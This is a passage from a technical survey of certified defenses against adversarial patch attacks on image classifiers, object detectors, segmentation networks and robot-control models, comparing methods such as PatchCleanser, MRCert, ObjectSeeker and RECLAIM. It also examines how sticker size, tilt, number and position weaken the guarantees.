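The defender could ignore the undefended answer and only require all the masked copies to agree. This would certify some images whose patch fools the network only when no mask is present. It still wouldn't certify an image if the patch changes the answer under even one mask that leaves the patch visible, because the copy under m* would disagree.

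If the original image did not pass the check, an attacked version may pass with a wrong label. In the dog example, if the patched photograph gives "cat" under every pair of masks, it gets a certificate for "cat". The certificate is valid because PatchCleanser also returns "cat" for the unaltered photograph, where mask B disagrees with the majority and adding a second mask doesn't change its answer.

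### MRCert and its extra masks

Zhou and colleagues instead propose a defense called MRCert, which treats images that seem unaltered differently from those that seem to contain a patch. It applies the following tests in order and stops at the first that succeeds. A combination may include the same mask more than once.

| Case | Test | Answer | Condition for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every pair of masks gives the undefended answer | The undefended answer | Every three masks also give it |
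| 2 | Under some mask, the label survives any two further masks | The label under that mask | Under some mask, the label survives any three further masks |
| 3 | Under some pair of masks, the label survives any two further masks | The label under that pair | No certificate |
| 4 | No earlier test succeeds | The undefended answer | No certificate |

An effective patch on a robust image usually leads to case 2. Suppose the input's label under mask m₁ is "dog" and stays "dog" with any three further masks. The certificate has to cover every image that differs from the input by a single patch, including the original image. For any such image, let m₂ be a mask that covers the difference. With both m₁ and m₂ applied, that image is identical to the input, so its label is "dog" even if two more masks are added.

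MRCert must therefore also return "dog" for the other image. The test in case 1 covers every pair of masks, including m₁ and m₂. The tests in cases 2 and 3 allow any two further masks, which could also be m₁ and m₂, so no other label can pass any of the three tests. "Dog" passes the test in case 3, so MRCert never reaches case 4.

To guarantee such a certificate after any single-patch attack, the classifier must give the original image the same label under every combination of four masks. With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, that would mean checking 66,711 distinct masked images, about a hundred times the 666 needed for its ordinary certificate. MRCert avoids most of this work by using PatchCURE's network, which reruns only the later layers. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds each. This is similar to PatchCleanser's time, but much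 too slow to certify every frame from a car's camera.

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on 500 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which cover 0.5% of the image. They attacked the undefended network from 80 random starting points per photograph and kept the worst result. The network mislabelled 85.4% of the patched photographs, including any it would have mislabelled without a patch. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of these, or about 150 photographs. PatchCURE certified none of them.

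The 35.1% figure depends on this attack, which did not target MRCert's own tests. The next table gives firmer bounds for unaltered photographs. There, "Any attack" means the share of photographs for which the defense returns the right label and a run-time certificate, whatever single patch the attacker adds.

| Patch | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified, unaltered photograph | Certified, any attack |
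|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | Column vote | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 by 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 by 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 by 32 | Column vote | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 by 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 by 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The guaranteed 38.7% is a share of all photographs. The 35.1% from the real attack is lower because it excludes patched photographs that the network still labelled correctly. Over all 500 patched photographs, MRCert gave a correct, certified answer for 44.2%.

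The sharp drop for the larger patch probably comes from the number of masks. Four masks can hide 12 of the network's 14 strips when sized for a 32-pixel patch, and eight when sized for a 16-pixel patch.

MRCert also recovers fewer labels than PatchCURE. With real 32 by 32 patches, it labelled 49.0% of the photographs correctly, and 24.8% with a certificate. PatchCURE labelled 62.2% correctly but couldn't certify any of its answers. PatchCURE is therefore better for a system that must act on every answer, while MRCert suits one that can slow down or ask for help when an answer has no certificate.

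Such a system would often need help. With protection against a 32 by 32 patch, MRCert has no correct, certified answer for about 60% of unaltered photographs. A missing certificate then works much like an alarm, which an attacker may be able to trigger. The proof rules this out for only 15.6% of photographs.

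## Object detection, segmentation and robot control

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, so Eykholt and colleagues had to crop the stop sign out of each photograph by hand. A car must first find the sign with an object detector, a network that returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Detectors are open to a new attack, the hiding attack, in which a patch makes them miss an object. The patch doesn't have to touch the object. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, cite a printed patch that hid objects far from it. They concentrate on hiding attacks because a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian can still stop, while a car that detects nothing may not.

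### An alarm for hidden objects

DetectorGuard offers a form of certified detection. For a certified object, it either reports a box that covers part of the object or raises an alarm, whatever the patch looks like.

DetectorGuard runs two networks on the same image. One is an ordinary detector, and the other has small receptive fields, like PatchGuard, and marks the places where it finds evidence of any object. DetectorGuard raises an alarm if a large cluster of marks lies outside every box from the detector. Otherwise, it returns the boxes. It treats a box without any marks as correct, because the second network misses many real objects.

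The certificate depends only on the second network. Each of its features can add evidence for an object but can't subtract any, so the worst a patch can do is reduce the features it touches to zero. The defender zeroes those features for every patch position and checks whether a cluster of marks still remains inside the object's true box. If one always does, the attacker can't hide the object undetected, because either a predicted box overlaps the object or the cluster matches no box and triggers the alarm.

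On unaltered images, the defense lowered average precision by less than one point, and with a standard detector, YOLOv4, it raised false alarms on 1.6% to 4.0% of images. But few objects are certified. For a patch covering about 0.6% of the image, Xiang and Mittal certified 24.6% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, when the patch was far from the object, and 7.5% when it was on the object. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, the figures were 30.6% and 2.1%, so the guarantee covers almost no car, cyclist or pedestrian that carries the patch. The rates are low partly because many objects are small. In COCO, a harder collection of photographs, more than 44% of the objects are smaller than the patch.

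### Detecting objects in half an image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the alarm and certifies more objects. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it hides one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse, making 120 masked images in total. Any line that doesn't cross the patch has one side without a patch, where the detector can find objects without interference from the patch.

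Unlike PatchCleanser's masks, these lines do not depend on the patch's size or shape. The defender needs to assume a patch size only when computing certificates, because no proof can cover a patch of unlimited size.

The detector usually finds the same object in many of the masked images. ObjectSeeker therefore discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box with the same label from the full image. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily. The attacker controls the full image and could try to exploit the discarding step, so the proof has to show that discarding a good box does no harm.

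Suppose an object fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels. In a masked image without the patch, the detector finds a box of 70 by 100 pixels, of which 60 columns lie on the object and 10 outside it. If ObjectSeeker discards this box, some box from the full image must cover more than 60% of its 7,000 pixels, or 4,200. At most 1,000 of those lie outside the object, so the other box covers more than 3,200 pixels of the object, or 32%. If ObjectSeeker keeps the box, merging can only enlarge it. In general, the guaranteed share of the object is

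(0.6 × area of the masked box − its area outside the object) / area of the object.

An object is certified if, for every patch position, at least one masked image that fully hides the patch contains a box whose overlap with the object exceeds a chosen threshold. The main results use a threshold of zero, so any overlap is enough.

The table shows the share of objects certified against a square patch covering 1% of the image. Both defenses use the same base detector. In the last column, the guarantee also covers the object's label. "Far" means that the gap between the patch and the object is more than 10% of the image's height and width.

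| Collection and patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker | ObjectSeeker, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, far from the object | 31.2% | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| PASCAL VOC, near the object | 23.0% | 58.0% | 55.2% |
| PASCAL VOC, on the object | 10.4% | 26.9% | 22.5% |
| COCO, far from the object | 11.4% | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| COCO, near the object | 6.8% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| COCO, on the object | 2.4% | 14.2% | 11.7% |

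At these settings, the detector finds 80% of the PASCAL VOC objects and 60% of the COCO objects when there is no patch, so the share of objects certified cannot exceed those figures. An attacker who can choose any position will put the patch on the object. Xiang and colleagues found that the share of objects certified against patches at all positions is the same as the share certified against patches on the object.

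Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed the results when the patch was near the object or far from it, without covering it. This suggests that ObjectSeeker confines the patch's influence to its surroundings quite well, but objects that the patch partly or wholly covers remain hard. Running the detector on 120 masked images takes a lot of computation, but with eight GPUs and some other optimisations, ObjectSeeker reached 25 frames per second on PASCAL VOC.

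The definition of a certified object is weak, though. A box that fills the image covers every object, so an attacker who made the detector report one huge "car" would not violate the guarantee, even though a car's planner needs to know where the obstacle is. Xiang and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which requires the overlap of the reported and true boxes to exceed half of their combined area. Under this rule they certified about 50% of PASCAL VOC objects and 40% of COCO objects, but only against patches far from the object. Neither defense's guarantee rules out phantom objects, and a phantom pedestrian could make a car brake unnecessarily.

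### A certificate for each pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "sky". Certificates therefore apply to individual pixels, and the defender reports the share of pixels that are certified.

Masking is harder to use for segmentation than for classification, because the network must also label the pixels under the mask. Demasked smoothing, a defense by Yatsura and colleagues, uses an image-completion network to fill in the hidden parts before an ordinary segmentation network labels the result. Neither network needs special training.

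For certified recovery, the defense divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and deals them out to five views:

```
column            1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10
visible in view   A B C D E A B C D E
patch             . . P P . . . . . .
```

Each view shows a fifth of the image as separate stripes, and the completion network fills in the rest. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five views. If a pixel has the same label in all five views, it keeps that label in at least three after any attack, so the majority vote does not change. This holds even for pixels under the patch, whose labels are inferred from their surroundings.

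The spread of the stripes affects segmentation quality. Yatsura and colleagues also tried the single-column views of derandomized smoothing, with the same completion step. On 200 test images, the standard segmentation score, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over all classes, was 9.1 out of 100 with single columns and 19.1 with stripes.

For certified detection, the defense keeps the ordinary network's labels and applies PatchCensor's test to each pixel. It makes copies of the image, each with one column hidden and then filled in, and certifies a pixel if its label is the same in the original image and every copy. Otherwise, it raises an alarm at that pixel.

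On ADE20K, a collection with 150 classes, these were the results with the best segmentation network they tried:

| Guarantee | Patch size | Quality score, unaltered images | Pixels correct and certified | Certified share of a class, average over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% | 53.1 | 63.6% | 32.6% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 24.9 | 46.2% | 13.0% |

Detection leaves the labels unchanged but raises false alarms on 20% of the correctly labelled pixels. Recovery cuts the quality score by more than half, which would be hard to accept in a system where patches are rare.

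The last column indicates that large regions such as road, sky and buildings supply most of the certified pixels. For classes that typically fill more than a fifth of an image, recovery certified 41.3% of their pixels on average, about three times the average for all classes. A patch can completely cover a small object, in which case no method can tell what was there. These figures date from 2022, and later methods may do better.

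### Several labels for one image

A multi-label classifier lists the kinds of object in an image without locating them. *PatchDEMUX* treats this as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each label, and applies a single-label defense to each. If that defense is PatchCleanser, the same masked copies of the image can be used for every question, so 80 labels don't take 80 times as much computation as one.

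Counting correct images would be too strict here, since one mistake among 80 answers would spoil an image. The certificate instead gives lower bounds on recall, the share of the labels present that the system reports, and on precision, the share of its reported labels that are right. A label that is present and certified counts as a sure success. The bounds treat every uncertified label as a mistake:

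certified recall = sure successes / (sure successes + present labels without a certificate)

certified precision = sure successes / (sure successes + absent labels without a certificate)

These bounds are too pessimistic when different labels are vulnerable in different places. Suppose an image shows a dog, a bicycle and people, and none of the three labels has a certificate. A patch in the bottom left corner could remove "dog" or "bicycle", while only a patch near the top could remove "people". One patch can't be in both places, so at least one label survives and the certified recall is one third instead of zero. *PatchDEMUX* finds the position where a patch could remove the most labels and counts only those losses, so it guarantees how many labels survive but not which ones.

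On COCO with a 2% patch, the defense lowered average precision on unaltered images from 91.1 to 85.3. Certified average precision was 41.8 with the simple bounds and 44.9 with bounds that accounted for patch positions. Certified precision was 56.0% at a certified recall of 50%, but only 26.4% at a certified recall of 75%, so the defense gives little assurance that detections are correct in a system that must not miss objects.

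### Patches that disrupt robots

Vision-language models, such as the commercial ones that Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues misled, give text answers to questions about images. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and produces the robot's next movement. It repeats this many times, and each movement changes the next camera image.

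Patches can make these models fail almost completely, at least in simulation. The tests below use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm must move and arrange objects.

UADA, an attack from 2025, searches for a patch that pushes a robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on the open model OpenVLA in *RECLAIM*, and the model's success rate fell from 68.8% to zero in 240 attempts. *RECLAIM* also reports that in the original UADA work, the attack had a success rate of more than 43% in trials with a real robot.

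UADA's creators had full access to the model they attacked, but Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed a patch on one model and used it on another. Their patch shifts the model's internal representation of the image, draws the attention of the instruction's words to itself, and imitates the internal representation of phrases such as "pick up". It reduced the success rate of a later version of OpenVLA from 98.3% to 5.8%, while the best earlier patches left it at about 41% in the same test. The result depended on how similar the two models were. When they designed the patch on a model trained on recordings of real robots, the success rate was still 40.3%. They call this their physical setting, but these seem to be simulator runs too, because the victim models and their success rates without a patch were the same as before.

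### Damage that outlasts the patch

Removing a patch from a photograph undoes its effect on a classifier, but a robot may already have moved to a bad position by the time the patch is removed. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (September 2026) measured this lasting effect using EDPA, an attack that had cut success on LIBERO's longest tasks from 91% to 9% when the patch stayed in view. They removed the patch two seconds after it began to alter the robot's movements. Only 36.2% of the attempts still succeeded in the remaining time, whereas all of them succeeded without a patch.

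Any disturbance might leave a robot in a worse position, so they compared three others over the same period:

| Disturbance before removal | Success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% |
| Errors of the same size, always in one direction | 87.0% |
| Errors of the same size, in random directions | 89.9% |
| Patch of the same size with random content | 95.7% |

Neither the size of the errors nor their persistence in one direction therefore explains much of the damage, and Wu and colleagues don't know what does. No object left the workspace and every failed attempt ran out of time, so the harm was not obviously irreversible. On another group of tasks, 39.3% of 89 attempts succeeded after the same delay. The first group had 69 attempts. All attempts in both groups were simulated, with patches pasted into the camera image.

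The speed of a defense is important. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the model to act correctly despite the patch. With the patch still in view, the success rate rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when this version took control 0.4 seconds after the patch began to alter the robot's movements, but only to 20.5% when it took control after two seconds.

RECLAIM, from November 2026, needs no extra training. It finds regions that keep attracting the model's attention, discounts the robot's own arm and gripper, and tests several ways of blurring, greying or filling in each region. It selects for edits that draw attention away from the region and make the next movement more certain. Against UADA, RECLAIM raised success from zero to 52.9%, and against three other attacks success reached between 38.3% and 54.6%. On a second robot model, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.1%. When no patch was present,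 RECLAIM lowered success on the longest tasks from 50% to 30%.

Zhu and colleagues tested patches made in advance but no adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker could look for a patch that changes the robot's movements without receiving much attention, so these success rates may well fall against such an attack.

Neither defense is certified, and neither are the image-cleaning methods that Zhu and colleagues use for comparison. Wu and colleagues cite only one certified patch defense, PatchCleanser, which protects classifiers.

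### What a certificate for a sequence would state

Certificates for single frames can be useful against hiding attacks on video. If an object has an ObjectSeeker certificate in one frame, the detector will report it in that frame regardless of the patch, so the object can't stay hidden throughout the video. This assumes that the car reaches that frame as expected and early enough to react. Xiang and Mittal leave the use of several frames to future work.

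A missing certificate matters more in robot control, because it can void the guarantee for the rest of the run. Suppose every image in an unpatched run has a certificate that the model's movement stays the same under any patch. With a patch present, the robot then makes the same first movement, reaches the same position and sees the same scene apart from the patch, and this repeats until the run ends. If one frame lacks a certificate, the robot may move differently there, and the later certificates would then apply to scenes it never sees. LIBERO's shorter tasks allow up to 220 steps. If 99% of frames had certificates and the missing ones were independent of each other, only 11% of runs of that length would have a certificate for every frame.

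A certificate for the whole task has to include the effect of movements on later images. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, R(s) the camera image of that state, D the defended model, and f the physics that turns a state and a movement into the next state. An attacker can produce any sequence with

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, D(x′ₜ)), where x′ₜ is in A(R(sₜ)).

The certificate would guarantee that the robot completes its task within H steps in every such sequence. A more modest certificate might guarantee only that the robot never hits a person.

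If a patch is visible for only k steps, the defender could instead prove that the robot can still finish the task from every state the attacker can reach by then. Wu and colleagues use Q(s, H) for the probability that the robot succeeds within H steps from state s once the patch is gone. The certificate would require Q(s, H − k) = 1 for all those states. This is impossible for at least 64% of the undefended model's attempts on the long tasks, because a single patch made those attempts fail in their experiment.

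Existing methods would be hard to apply even to a single step. OpenVLA outputs each part of a movement as one of a fixed list of values, so PatchCleanser could in principle treat each part as a label. But two-mask correctness requires exactly the same value under every pair of masks, although a neighbouring value would often work as well. OpenVLA also took 265 milliseconds per step in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so running it on 36 masked copies of an image one after another would take about 9.5 seconds per movement.

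## Size, shape, number and position of real stickers

A patch certificate covers a fixed set of image regions. For most defenses, these regions are every possible position of a single upright square of known size. An attacker with real stickers has no reason to stay within that set, and may use a long or tilted sticker, or several at once.

In their 2023 survey of 17 certified defenses, Xiang and colleagues found that most dealt with a single small patch covering about 2% of the image. Only three had achieved much certified robustness against two patches, and only five against a patch covering more than 10% of the image. The assumption of a single small patch is still common. Lyu and colleagues, for example, model the patch in CertMask as a solid rectangle whose dimensions the defender knows.

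### A sticker grows as the camera approaches

In a simple camera model, the width of an object in the image is

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance.

Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a stop sign 75 cm wide with a 10 cm sticker on it:

| Distance | Width of sticker | Width of sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 23.4 m | 4 pixels | 32 pixels |
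| 5 m | 20 pixels | 150 pixels |
| 3.1 m | 32 pixels | 240 pixels |

Suppose the defender certifies the full camera frame against patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The sticker is too large for the certificate when the camera is within 3.1 m. For a road sign this is probably harmless, because the car should have reacted long before then. But a 30 cm poster reaches 32 pixels at 9.4 m, so the certificate doesn't cover it at closer distances.

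Beyond 23.4 m, the allowed patch is larger than the sign, so a certificate would have to hold even if the attacker replaced the sign with something else. A limit in pixels is therefore far too large for distant objects and too small for near ones.

Cropping the image to the sign mostly solves the problem that a sticker's size in pixels changes with distance. The sticker always spans 10/75 of the sign's width, so if the software resizes every crop to 224 pixels wide, the sticker is about 30 pixels wide at any distance. But the certificate then depends on the crop. If an attack on the object detector makes it crop to half the sign's width, the same sticker spans about 60 pixels.

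Enlarging a small crop also spreads the sticker over more pixels. At 50 m, the 2-pixel sticker rarely lines up with the camera's pixel grid, so it can affect three pixels across and three down. Stretching the 15-pixel sign to 224 pixels turns each three into about 45, well over the limit. At 5 m, the sticker affects at most 21 of the sign's 150 pixels in each dimension, which become about 31 after resizing. Resizing methods that blend neighbouring pixels spread it a little further.

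The defender can avoid this by computing the certificate for the image before enlargement. Salman and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10 by making the enlargement part of the network and certifying changes to the original 32 by 32 pixels.

*REAP* (Hingun, 2023) is a benchmark for testing attacks and defenses more realistically than with patches of fixed pixel size. It has 14,651 photographs of road signs, and its software draws any digital patch onto each sign in the right place, at the right camera angle and in matching light.

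### When the patch is larger than planned

For a 32-pixel sticker, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. If the sticker is 33 pixels wide instead, it has 36,864 possible positions in the photograph, and in 1,520 of them no mask covers it completely. At 40 pixels, no mask covers it completely in about a third of the positions.

An attacker who knows the masks can choose one of those positions. Every masked copy then shows at least a sliver of the sticker, so the proof no longer guarantees a correct answer for any of them. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines PatchCleanser's robustness. The defense may still work at 33 pixels, because a sliver one pixel wide may be too little to fool the network, but nobody has proved that it does.

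Salman and colleagues called PatchGuard's guarantees "brittle" because each PatchGuard model is configured for a maximum patch size and certifies nothing against larger patches. PatchGuard's results for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image came from three separately configured models.

The column vote doesn't have this problem, because the defender uses the patch size only after counting the votes. With columns 19 pixels wide, a photograph whose winning label leads by 120 votes is certified against every patch up to 41 pixels wide. Salman and colleagues' base transformer certified 43.8%, 38.3% and 34.3% at the same three patch sizes without any change to the model.

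Their criticism also applies to PatchCleanser, whose masks are sized for a single maximum patch size. PatchCleanser is less affected in practice because, up to a point, a generous limit reduces clean accuracy very little. With a limit of 192 by 192 pixels, however, each of the 36 masks has to hide 77% of the photograph, and clean accuracy falls to 0.1%, no better than guessing.

### Tilted stickers

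If a square sticker of side a hangs at an angle θ, the smallest upright square that contains it has side

a × (cos θ + sin θ), for angles up to 90 degrees.

A square sticker of side a, rotated by 45 degrees, needs an upright square of side 1.41a to contain it, which has twice the sticker's area. At that angle, a certificate for 32 by 32 pixels covers stickers only up to 22 pixels wide. A 32-pixel sticker tilted by just 5 degrees needs an upright square of 35 pixels, so a certificate sized to the sticker's exact width does not cover it.

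Covering the 32-pixel sticker at every angle requires a patch size limit of 46 pixels. PatchCleanser's masks would grow from 64 to 75 pixels. Its certified accuracy would probably be between 59.0%, its result for a patch about 39 pixels wide (3% of the image), and 46.1%, its result for a patch 64 pixels wide. In the column vote, the tilted sticker can touch 64 columns instead of 50, so the winning label needs a lead of 128 votes instead of 100.

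Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, designed a defense with affine transformations of the patch in mind. These include rotation, stretching and slanting, and they happen naturally when a camera films a flat sticker. The defense classifies random crops of the image separately and returns the most common label. A patch can affect only the crops that include part of it, which limits how many votes the attacker controls. Lin and colleagues report that the method is particularly effective against patches transformed in these ways.

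Random cropping's performance in other respects is less clear. Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy and faster inference than earlier defenses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Salman and colleagues describe it as performing similarly to the original column vote, but with better guarantees against the worst transformation of the patch. The 2023 survey places it in the lowest category for both clean accuracy and robustness, and in the highest for computation required. Using a vision transformer as the base classifier greatly improved the column vote and might also improve random cropping.

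### Strips and other rectangles

PatchCleanser can handle other shapes if its mask set covers them. Xiang and colleagues tested it against an attacker who may use any upright rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. That is at most 501 pixels, in thousands of possible shapes from 1 by 224 to 22 by 22. Six larger rectangles are enough to cover them all:

| Height of patch | Greatest possible width | Covering rectangle, height by width |
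|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5 by 224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12 by 83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23 by 38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39 by 20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84 by 12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224 by 5 |

The second column follows from the area. A patch 13 to 23 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide (501 / 13, rounded down), so it fits inside a rectangle of 23 by 38. The defender builds masks for each of the six rectangles and combines them into one set. PatchCleanser's algorithm and proof stay the same.

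The next table gives certified accuracy in this test and in a test with two patches. Xiang and colleagues used 500 random test images from each dataset, so the figures for single squares differ slightly from those on the full test sets. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

| What the attacker may use | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
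| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square, 2% of the image | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

Allowing the patch to be any rectangle lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points, a larger drop than doubling the area of a square patch causes. Long strips probably cause much of this drop. If the defender uses six masks from top to bottom for a strip of 5 by 224 pixels, each mask has to be 41 pixels high and as wide as the photograph. Two of these masks hide 37% of the photograph, while two masks for a 1% square hide only 12%.

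In return, the certificate covers thin marks that no useful square certificate can. The 448-pixel scratch described earlier is within the limit if it runs horizontally or vertically. If it runs diagonally, the smallest upright rectangle around it is the entire image, so the defender would need diagonal masks as well, or a few-pixel certificate, which doesn't depend on shape.

For irregular shapes, a defender can also analyse one chosen region of one image. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) does this for an image of a German stop sign, where the region is a jagged triangle that a sunbeam might cover. Sunlight only adds brightness, so each pixel in the triangle may take any value from its original one up to white. The method gradually builds a set of images for which the network provably keeps its label, with a target of 90% of the volume of the allowed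 images. That is reasonable evidence about sunlight, which isn't chosen to fool the network, but an attacker who can choose the pixels needs only one misclassified image in the remaining 10%.

### Two stickers need four masks

If there are two patches, PatchCleanser has to hide both at once. Xiang and colleagues treat every pair of masks as a single mask, and at least one such pair hides both patches. The proof for one patch then applies, but because it combines two pairs, the classifier must be right on the unaltered image under every choice of up to four masks. In general, protection against K patches requires correct answers under every choice of up to 2K masks.

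The number of masked images grows quickly with the number of patches. With 36 masks, one patch requires 666 images. Two patches require 66,711, because they add 7,140 triples of masks and 58,905 groups of four. The times below assume a network that classifies 200 images per second.

| Separate patches | Most masks used together | Distinct masked images | Estimated time per certified photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
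| 1 | 2 | 666 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 66,711 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 2,391,495 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 8 | 40,999,515 | 2 days |

Zhou and colleagues note in their work on MRCert that detecting patches requires half as many masks at a time as recovering the correct label. Detecting two patches therefore takes the same 666 masked images as recovering the label when there is one patch.

Using four masks instead of two takes more computing time and also hides more of the object. With 36 masks for a 1% square, a group of four can hide 24% of a photograph, while a pair of masks for a 2% square hides at most 16%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square, although the attacker controls about the same number of pixels in both cases.

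Voting defenses are also weaker against multiple patches. A 22-pixel patch, which covers about 1% of the photograph, can touch 40 columns of width 19. Two such patches far apart can touch 80, so the winning label must lead by more than 160 votes out of 224. For one 32-pixel patch, it must lead by more than 100.

The stop-sign attack of Eykholt and colleagues used several separate stickers. A single square may cover them all if they are close together, but it must be nearly as large as the sign if they sit at opposite edges.

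### A mask over the speed limit

Most patch certificates cover every position a sticker could take, so position seems easier to handle than size, shape or number. Some positions still matter far more than others, as Saxena and colleagues showed when they applied PatchCleanser to German road signs.

The experiments used a dataset with 43 classes of sign, 26,640 training images and 12,630 test images, and evaluated every model on the same 2,000 test images. One model was a small convolutional network trained from scratch on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The other was a ResNet-50 for images of 128 by 128 pixels, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The patch was a square covering 2.4% of the image, which is 5 by 5 pixels in the small images and 20 by 20 in the larger ones. PatchCleanser used 36 masks, each 9 by 9 pixels for the small images and 38 by 38 for the larger ones.

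With ordinary training, the defended models labelled 93.8% and 96.1% of the unaltered signs correctly, but certified only 1.7% and 4.8%. A sign's meaning usually depends on a small symbol in the middle. Saxena and colleagues found that the small network mislabelled about 3% of signs when a single mask was at the edge of the image, and 50% to 59% when the mask was at any of four positions over the centre. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and the small network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test images.

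They then trained both networks on images of signs, covering every image with two masks from the defense's own set of 36. They chose one mask at random from the full set. They chose the other from the 16 masks nearest the centre half the time, and from the full set otherwise. They did not change the defense or its proof.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, no defense | Accuracy under attack, defended |
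|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked signs | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, adding PatchCleanser made both networks slightly less accurate under attack. The networks made so many errors on masked signs that the second round of masking often produced a wrong label. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

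The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the new training method. Xiang and colleagues normally train PatchCleanser's networks with Cutout, which blanks out random squares, while the networks with ordinary training here had never seen a covered sign. Much of the gain might have come from any kind of masking, so the experiment shows that some training on covered signs is essential, but not that using the defense's own masks, or favouring the centre, works better than Cutout. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once per method, and all their patches were digital.

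For signs, it would help a defender very little to rule out positions that an attacker can't reach, such as the sky behind the sign, because the most damaging positions are in the middle of the sign, where anyone can put a sticker.

### When a sticker can cover all the evidence

No training method can certify every sign, because a small patch can remove the difference between two signs. Two photographs might be identical except that one shows a speed limit of 30 and the other a limit of 80. Closing the two gaps on the left side of a 3 roughly turns it into an 8. If a patch is large enough to change one gap but not both, closing the upper gap of the 3 can produce the same image as opening the lower gap of the 8. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it can't be certified as correct on both photographs.

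One attacker can start with the 30 sign and close the upper gap, while another starts with the 80 sign and opens the lower gap. If they match the paint exactly, both end up with the same picture. Certifying the first photograph requires the defense to classify that picture as "30", and certifying the second requires "80". So no defense can certify both photographs, however good its network is.

The same argument works whenever two allowed patches together can cover every difference between two images with different labels. Call the images x and z, and the two patches P and Q. Build a third image that equals z inside P and x everywhere else. It differs from x only inside P, and from z only inside Q, so

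it belongs to both A(x) and A(z).

This limit resembles PatchCleanser's condition that the classifier be correct under every pair of masks. Some version of that condition is unavoidable even when there is only one patch. PatchCleanser requires more than the limit does, mainly because its masks are larger than the patch.

A detector could raise an alarm at the half-altered digit, since it looks like neither a proper 3 nor a proper 8. But if a single patch can cover the whole difference, the attacker can turn the 30 into a perfect 80. A detector that catches this would also have to raise an alarm at the genuine photograph of the 80 sign.

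People have the same limitation, since a driver will also read 80 if the vandal does a good job. A system with access to the road's usual speed limit, from a map or earlier signs, has other evidence, which the sticker can't cover.

A stop sign's octagonal shape, red colour and four letters all convey the same meaning, and a sticker covering 2% of the sign hides very little of that information. This redundancy makes certificates against small stickers realistic for stop signs, though they may never be realistic for many speed-limit signs.

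### What does the retrained network rely on?

Saxena and colleagues say that favouring the centre in training forces the network to rely on peripheral cues. The edge of a stop sign is informative, but the edge of a speed-limit sign is a red ring that looks the same for every speed limit, so it is unclear what else the network could be using to tell the limits apart.

A single 38-pixel mask covers 30% of the width of the crop, so it often leaves an edge of a digit visible. But two masks can sit side by side and hide a strip 76 pixels wide and 38 high, which is probably enough to cover both digits on many signs. If the network still classifies the speed limit correctly, it may have learned something about the surroundings. Signs for 80 probably stand beside different kinds of road from signs for 30, with different backgrounds and perhaps different motion blur.

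A certificate that depends on the background is still valid for the patch set, because the patch cannot change the rest of the picture. But certified accuracy predicts performance only on similar images. A network that recognises a 30 sign by the houses behind it will misread an 80 sign in front of similar houses, even without a sticker.

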